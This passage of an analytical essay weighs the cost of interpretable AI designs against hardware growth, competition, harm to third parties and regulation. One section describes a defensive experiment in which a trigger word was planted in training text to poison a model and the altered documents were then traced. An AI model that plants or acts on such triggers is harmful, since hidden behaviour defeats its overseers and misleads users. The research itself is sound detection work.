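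To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The weight counted as interpretable if this undid at least three-quarters of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than a quarter. They rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would explain nothing. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed on new text:

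| Model | Passed one test | Passed reliably over ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design as the replication's | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5% | 0.4% |

A conference abstract of the same research, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the easier test. Under the stricter test, the sparse models' advantage looks larger, but most of their working weights have no reliable description.

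The descriptions also usually concern only one or two neighbouring words, and a reader can learn from them when a weight matters but not what it does. This is like knowing when each line of a program runs without being able to read the line. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found that using a different language model to write the rules could change the share that passed by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

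### Explaining a model during training or afterwards

The usual alternative to a legible design is to train an ordinary model and then add a sparse autoencoder to explain it. Mack and colleagues compared this approach with their ParityTransformer, whose feed-forward parts can act only on features that a researcher can list:

| Test | ParityTransformer | Ordinary model explained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
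| Highest score for steering text towards a concept | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy in detecting concepts from a few features | 0.802 | 0.769 to 0.786 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions of features | 0.796 | 0.859 to 0.891 |

Steering means strengthening a feature while the model generates text. A language model scored the text for fluency and for how strongly the feature's concept appeared. Steering reduced fluency less in the ParityTransformer.

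Mack and colleagues also counted how many features they had to edit to reverse a model's answer on three well-studied tasks, including choosing a pronoun. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits on all three. Its advantage was smallest on the task that depends most on attention, which the design leaves unrestricted.

The ParityTransformer did worse only on the written descriptions, a test of how well a description of a feature predicts where the feature will be active. Mack and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders attached to untrained, random networks scored nearly as well on such tests as those attached to trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so those scores must come from patterns in the text or from the autoencoder. The editing results therefore deserve more weight, because they depend on what the model computes.

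Whether the improvement is worth roughly eight times the training computation depends on its purpose. An extra 1.6 percentage points of accuracy would hardly justify it for someone who only wants to detect a concept. The stronger reason to accept the extra computation is that the feed-forward parts can't use any information outside the listed features, whereas an autoencoder may miss some of what an ordinary model uses.

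Mack and colleagues tried one practical task, which was to find the training documents responsible for an unwanted behavior. They trained a model further on text in which they had inserted the word "confidential" after "deploy" 1,024 times. They then used the model's features to search for 100 altered documents among 12,800 clean ones. The ParityTransformer's features worked about as well as an autoencoder's, but both found only a small share of the altered documents.

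### Whether the names mean what they say

Unusually, the developers of Steerling-8B tested part of it on people. A language model had named Steerling-8B's concepts, and Madsen and colleagues worried that it might have given sensible names to meaningless groups of text. They showed nine people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without the names. In 55% of the responses, people thought the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent.

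Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing who had written each name. The language model's names averaged 3.98, and names written by people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

The names therefore fit the text they label. The study did not test whether people who see the names understand Steerling-8B better. A direct test would resemble the 1981 quiz on modular programs. Researchers would show the explanations to one group but not to another, then ask both to predict the model's answers to new questions.

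A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues describe, for example, a concept named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The model's record would correctly show how much the concept contributed to an output, and removing the concept would change the score by exactly that amount. But someone who read only the name would not suspect that gender had played a part. They call this mismatch between an accurate record and an incomplete name a failure of semantic faithfulness.

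It is also unclear how much of a prediction comes from concepts that people can read by name. Madsen and colleagues attribute 88% to concepts, but that figure includes unnamed ones, so the share from named concepts is at most 88%.

The measure adds up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs. Suppose named concepts add 5 points to a word's score, unnamed concepts subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is then 90%, although their net contribution is only half of the final score of 2. However, Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the concepts provide most of the information the model uses on those benchmarks.

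Steering is a more direct check that the concepts affect the output. At the end of the main training, Madsen and colleagues compared steering with describing the concept in the prompt, for 72 concepts. On scales from 0 to 2, steering scored higher for the concept's presence (1.07 against 0.91) but much lower for writing quality (0.97 against 1.59). Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they steered. Further training, some of it on steering, raised steering's scores to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality. A user who wants text on a given subject can ask for it in the prompt, so steering is more useful for suppressing a concept or checking what it does.

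### Code that people no longer write

People most need to understand code when they write and repair it themselves, and AI now writes much of the new code. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) is named for the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands. Reviewing a colleague's code used to spread knowledge through a team, but AI can produce code faster than people can review it, and the code often looks tidy enough to approve without much thought.

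Osmani describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar library. Those with an AI assistant took about as long as those without one but scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Scores also seem to have depended heavily on how engineers used the AI. Those who had it write the code scored below 40%, while those who asked it conceptual questions scored above 65%.

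This could raise or lower the value of readable code. If AI agents do most of the repairs, a company spends less on programmers, so readable code can save it less in labour. Agents may benefit from good structure too, since an agent that can fix a fault by reading one module processes far fewer tokens than one that has to read ten. Osmani expects engineers who understand the whole system to become more valuable, because someone has to recognise changes that only look harmless.

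Companies can test the code instead of reading it, but people write tests only for problems they have thought of. Osmani's example is an item that becomes completely transparent while a user drags it across the screen, a problem no one would have written a test for.

### Proof instead of reading

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. In this method, called formal verification, someone states a property the code should have, and a person or a machine writes a mathematical proof that the code has it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step. Bad proofs from a language model do no harm because the checker rejects them, and a user who trusts the checker doesn't have to follow the proof.

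Cost has been the obstacle to formally verifying software. Verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs much cheaper, which would let companies verify far more of their software.

Even a proof that takes little effort to produce covers only the property proved. For example, a proof might show that a photo viewer never crashes from a memory error on any file of up to one megabyte, which is far more files than ordinary testing could try. But the viewer could still crash on larger files or show the wrong colours.

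A proof needs a precise specification, and specifications can be wrong too. Suppose a programmer requires only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input.

The company Succinct used Anthropic's model Claude to verify the mathematics behind its system VEIL. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the work took one to two times as long as writing the research paper and exposed a bug. But a mistake in the part that people have to take on trust made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. Claude still proved the stronger version, though the weaker one would have been easier. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool that helped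 people review the work, so verification still required careful human reading.

Some specifications are short, such as "This program never reads memory it does not own," which applies to almost any software. A specification of everything a program should do is much longer, and Osmani points out that one detailed enough to describe a program completely is more or less the program itself.

Most of what people want from an AI model has no precise specification. A hospital that uses a model to answer patients' questions could require that the model never send a patient's record to an outside address. Programmers can state that rule exactly, build it into the software around the model, and prove that the software enforces it. The hospital also wants the advice to suit each patient, but doctors may disagree about what that means, and no one can write it as a formula that software could check. To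 judge the advice, the hospital still has to rely on testing, doctors' reviews of the answers, and whatever explanation of the model's reasoning it can trust.

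## Who pays, and how long hardware growth takes to absorb the cost

A hospital that wants explanations it can trust has to buy them from a company that pays for the extra computation. Software companies could often rely on the next generation of processors to make up for slow code. AI chips are also improving quickly, so a legibility tax that looks prohibitive today might look modest in a few years.

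### Converting a tax into years

Suppose the computing power available for a job grows by a factor of g every year. After t years it has grown by gᵗ, which covers an overhead factor of k when gᵗ = k. The absorption time is therefore

t = ln k / ln g.

After that time, the legible version runs as fast on new machines as the opaque version did on the old ones.

Larus reported that processors improved by 40 to 50% a year, a rate at which they took about two years to absorb a twofold increase in computation and about six or seven to absorb a tenfold one. AI computing power has grown faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 2.5 years to absorb, a hundredfold increase about 5 and a thousandfold increase about 7.5, so even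 weight-sparse transformers might seem practical by the mid-2030s.

But much of this growth comes from companies buying more chips. A developer with a fixed budget gains only from improvements in performance per dollar, which Epoch AI puts at 49% a year since 2023. That is close to the rate at which ordinary processors used to improve, and it gives similar absorption times:

| k | Processors, 40–50% a year | AI computing power sold, 2.5-fold a year | AI chip performance per dollar, 49% a year |
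|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 months | 5 weeks | 3 months |
| 2 | 1.7–2.1 years | 9 months | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 5.7–6.8 years | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 100 | 11–14 years | 5 years | 11.5 years |
| 1,000 | 17–21 years | 7.5 years | 17 years |

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold in constant dollars, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. Investors supplied most of that money in the hope of more capable models. A developer that spent it on legibility instead would have to explain to them why its models had fallen behind.

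The 49% also averages two very different periods. Performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Hardware growth would take 40 years to absorb a factor of 10 at the first rate and a little over three years at the second.

Epoch AI calculates performance from the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet, but real programs may speed up by more or less than peak speed does. Weight-sparse transformers may gain less from new chips than ordinary models do, because they can hardly use the circuits behind a GPU's peak speed. AI agents seem to have gained more. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

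### Rivals buy the same chips

Absorption time is how long a legible model takes to reach an opaque model's original price, but customers compare legible models with the opaque models on sale the same day. If an answer costs 10 cents from a legible model and 1 cent from an opaque one, then after 5.8 years of 49% annual hardware growth the prices are 1 cent and 0.1 cents, so the legible model has become affordable but still costs 10 times as much as the opaque one (k = 10).

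How much this matters depends on what developers are competing on. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competition on performance, on cost and on how soon a system is ready. A developer facing a compute multiplier can accept a weaker model, spend more or wait, so the multiplier can become a handicap in any of the three.

The wait depends on how fast leading developers increase their training computation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A developer that increases its computation at the same rate, but needs k times as much for the same ability, stays ln k / ln 5 years behind. That is about 5 months for a k of 2, 1.4 years for a k of 10 and 4.3 years for a k of 1,000.

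In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first AI system to pass a certain level improves so fast that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. A project with a system twice as capable and half as expensive would still lose if it took 100 days longer. At fivefold yearly growth, a k of only 1.55 causes that delay. In another scenario, AI systems gradually take over more of the economy over several decades. A delay of a few months is then almost irrelevant, but the designs with the best combination of cost and performance succeed most, so a permanent k of 10 would still be a serious handicap.

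Someone with a fixed job to do can largely ignore this race. Suppose, with invented figures, that sorting a company's invoices costs $2,000 a year with an opaque model and $20,000 with a legible one, and that the legible model saves $3,000 a year in checking. That saving doesn't justify the extra $18,000. But after four and a half years of hardware growth at 49% a year, the extra cost has fallen to $3,000, and the saving covers it from then on. The legible model still costs ten times as much to run as the opaque one, but computation has become cheap relative to people's time. This is probably also how Python became affordable for so much ordinary work.

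### The break-even rule for a large AI service

Under the break-even rule, the largest acceptable k is 1 + sH/M, so it rises as the machine cost M falls. For a popular AI model, M is very large. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on computation and $100 million on the people who build, check and repair its model. Even if legibility made all of those people unnecessary, the limit would be 1.1, a tax of 10%. If it saved 30% of their work, the limit would be 1.03. A k of 2 would break even only if legibility saved $1 billion a year, ten times what the company spends on those people.

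Real companies spend relatively more on staff than this. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Company and period | Computation | Staff | Limit on k if legibility saved all staff costs | Limit if it saved a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $180 million | $48 million | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | $72 million | 1.38 | 1.04 |
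| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At most 1.43 | At most 1.04 |

The figure for Anthropic includes every cost except computation and is based on press reports from shortly before the end of the year. The other two figures include everyone on the payroll, such as salespeople and researchers working on new abilities, whose work a legible model would not replace. The last column is therefore more realistic than the one before it.

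Cheaper chips have not reduced these companies' total bills. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure has been quadrupling every year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 10% tax on that spending would come to almost $4 billion a year, more than the company spent on everything except computation in 2025. Its limit on k has therefore fallen, unless its labour costs have grown just as fast.

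### Counting harm to other people

The private limit leaves out people who are harmed but are neither the company nor its customers. Let D be the yearly cost of the harm a model does to them and d the share of it that legibility would prevent. Counting everyone's costs, legibility is worthwhile when

k < 1 + (sH + dD)/M.

Suppose the invented company's model does $500 million of harm a year, for example by rejecting loan applicants for bad reasons, and legibility would prevent 40% of it. With M at $1 billion, H at $100 million and s at 0.3, the limit rises from 1.03 to 1.23.

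If legibility has a k of 1.2, it costs the company $200 million a year and saves it $30 million in labour, while outsiders gain $200 million. Society gains $30 million overall, but the company loses $170 million and will not adopt it. The company would adopt it if courts made it pay for at least 85% of the harm, because legibility would then also save it at least $170 million in damages.

Liability works less well for very large accidents. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If legibility halved that chance, it would justify raising k by another 0.5. But no AI company could pay $1 trillion in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

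The estimate of d is the weakest part of this calculation because nobody has measured what share of the harm a legible model would prevent.

Leike based his doubts about a 10% tax on the fear of losing customers to a cheaper rival, and a rule that binds every developer removes that fear. There is some sign that developers see it this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that it will host outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow its pace only if the whole industry does. Slowing down costs a company much more than most forms of legibility would, but the same reasoning applies.

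### Overheads that software bears for safety

Computer users already bear several overheads for safety and security. One of the largest, though almost invisible, comes from the special processor hardware that most operating systems use to keep programs out of one another's memory. Aiken, Fähndrich and colleagues measured this overhead in *Deconstructing Process Isolation* by running Microsoft's Singularity system with and without the hardware protection. With it, a program that read thousands of files used 33% more processor cycles, while a compiler, which rarely communicates with other programs, used only about 2.5% more.

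The paper observes that people seldom notice this overhead, because almost every system in common use includes the hardware. The makers of processors and operating systems imposed it, and nearly every competitor has it too. A legibility tax that applied to every AI developer might become just as hard to notice.

Singularity could do without the hardware because it checked programs in software. These checks caught reads past the end of an array, invalid pointers, and data of the wrong type. Removing all of them saved 4.7% of cycles on the file program and 4.5% on the compiler, the figure Larus cited. In both cases, k was about 1.05.

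The overhead of bounds checks has since fallen sharply. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that adding them to the standard C++ library slowed the company's services by an average of 0.30%. Compilers can now detect and remove many redundant checks, and Google's engineers lowered the overhead from 0.35% by removing one unnecessary check. Carruth, a Google engineer, pointed out that the average mostly reflects a few very busy services that specialists have already optimised. This makes it more impressive than a similar figure for slow code, where the extra work might go unnoticed.

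With the checks on, Google found more than 1,000 bugs, and crashes caused by invalid memory access fell by 30%. The company bore the overhead itself and kept much of the benefit, so it had no need to wait for its rivals. It also let its teams make exceptions. Only five services opted out completely, and programmers turned off individual checks in just seven places (Sutter, 2026, *Poll*). Apple has adopted the same checks, and the C++ committee has included them in the language's 2026 standard, again with a way to opt out. Competitors will therefore share the overhead, but the committee acted only after Google and Apple had shown that it was small.

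The protections against Spectre and Meltdown slowed computers more. These processor flaws, disclosed in 2018, could let one program work out another's secret data from the way processors guess what to do next. Phoronix's *The Current Spectre / Meltdown Mitigation Overhead Benchmarks On Linux 5.0* compared performance with and without Linux's default protections on 57 tests. The protections reduced performance by about 13% on one Intel chip and 17% on another, which puts k at 1.15 and 1.20.

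The makers of processors and operating systems added this overhead after people had bought their computers. Most owners left it on, although Linux users who trusted all of their programs could switch it off. The overhead also differed between competing processors because they had different flaws. In at least one of Phoronix's tests, an AMD chip lost less performance than the two Intel chips.

Behrens's *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* presents a kernel design that avoided up to half of the protections' overhead on older processors. A related 2022 paper by Behrens, Adam Belay and Frans Kaashoek found that on newer processors the overhead had fallen to about 3% for programs that rely heavily on the operating system. It was still about 20% on a JavaScript test, because the overhead of two of the protections had not fallen much.

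### Code that inspectors can trace

The overhead most similar to a legibility tax comes from aviation. For software whose failure could bring down an airliner, certification guidance requires extra verification of any machine code that inspectors can't trace to a line of source code. An optimising compiler makes tracing difficult because it rearranges, merges and deletes steps. Manufacturers have therefore often switched optimisation off, so that each statement in the source produces a predictable pattern of machine instructions.

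Compiling without optimisation can more than double a program's running time. Xavier Leroy, who led the development of the CompCert compiler, reported in 2009 that its code ran more than twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC, a widely used compiler, and only 12% slower than GCC's code at a standard level of optimisation. Leroy's team had proved mathematically that CompCert preserves a program's meaning. In 2012 engineers working with Airbus evaluated it for flight-control software, hoping that the proof would let them use optimised code without losing the assurance that the predictable patterns of unoptimised code had provided. A better compiler could thus remove most of the overhead.

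Regulators impose this requirement on every maker of large airliners, so none of them can undercut the others by ignoring it. The cost is also small, because a flight-control program has a fixed amount of work to do and a faster processor adds little to the cost of an aircraft. In the break-even rule, M is tiny and the harm from a mistake is enormous.

Some AI systems are in a similar position. A model that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first may handle a few hundred cases a day. If each decision takes one cent's worth of computation, even a k of 100 adds only 99 cents per decision, much less than the cost of a nurse's time. The total could still be large if the hospital had to pay for training the model, so the extra cost is easiest to afford when many hospitals share one model. The extra cost is harder to justify for a general chatbot, because most of its millions of answers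 concern matters like holiday plans, where a mistake does little damage.

For such a chatbot, bounds checks are a better precedent. A developer could make a concept layer or a monitor standard if it added only a few per cent of overhead, and allow exceptions where speed matters most. The processor flaws suggest that developers might also quickly accept an overhead of 15 or 20% that they would previously have refused, if a serious accident showed that something dangerous had gone undetected in an opaque model. They would need to have the method ready, however, because training a new legible model takes much longer than installing a software update.

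### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest requirements. For high-risk uses such as hiring, school admissions and credit scoring, developers must document their systems and make them log events automatically. The systems must also be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for such uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

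The Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to describe neurons or circuits, and developers don't have to use an interpretable design. A bank that uses a short list of rules can comply easily, but one that uses a large language model may have difficulty showing that its explanation is faithful, even if it keeps records of the model's inputs and outputs.

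European data protection law may be stricter on this point. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A plausible explanation that didn't describe how the assessment was actually made would presumably not be enough either.

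US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, and they have long used scoring models that produce a short list of these reasons with each score. All lenders in the market face the same requirement, so it doesn't put any of them at a competitive disadvantage.

Aviation regulators have also begun to consider machine learning. In 2024, the EU's aviation safety agency published guidance that includes explainability among its objectives. Inspectors can't apply the old method directly, because a trained network has no source code to trace its weights to. They can still trace a requirement to the data and tests the developers used, which is a weaker form of traceability.

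### What buyers have paid for

Lenders buy models that give reasons, but the law largely requires them to, so their purchases don't show what they would pay for legibility itself. Red Hat's customers chose to pay, but for a different kind of assurance. OpenAI bears the cost of monitoring Astra, and its customers can't buy the same model for less without the monitoring.

No buyer seems to have published what it paid for a language model that was more legible than the alternative. This may reflect a lack of demand, but there has also been little to buy, since Steerling-8B appeared only in 2026 and is weaker than other models of its size. A clearer test would be for a hospital or bank to ask suppliers to price the same model with and without faithful explanations.
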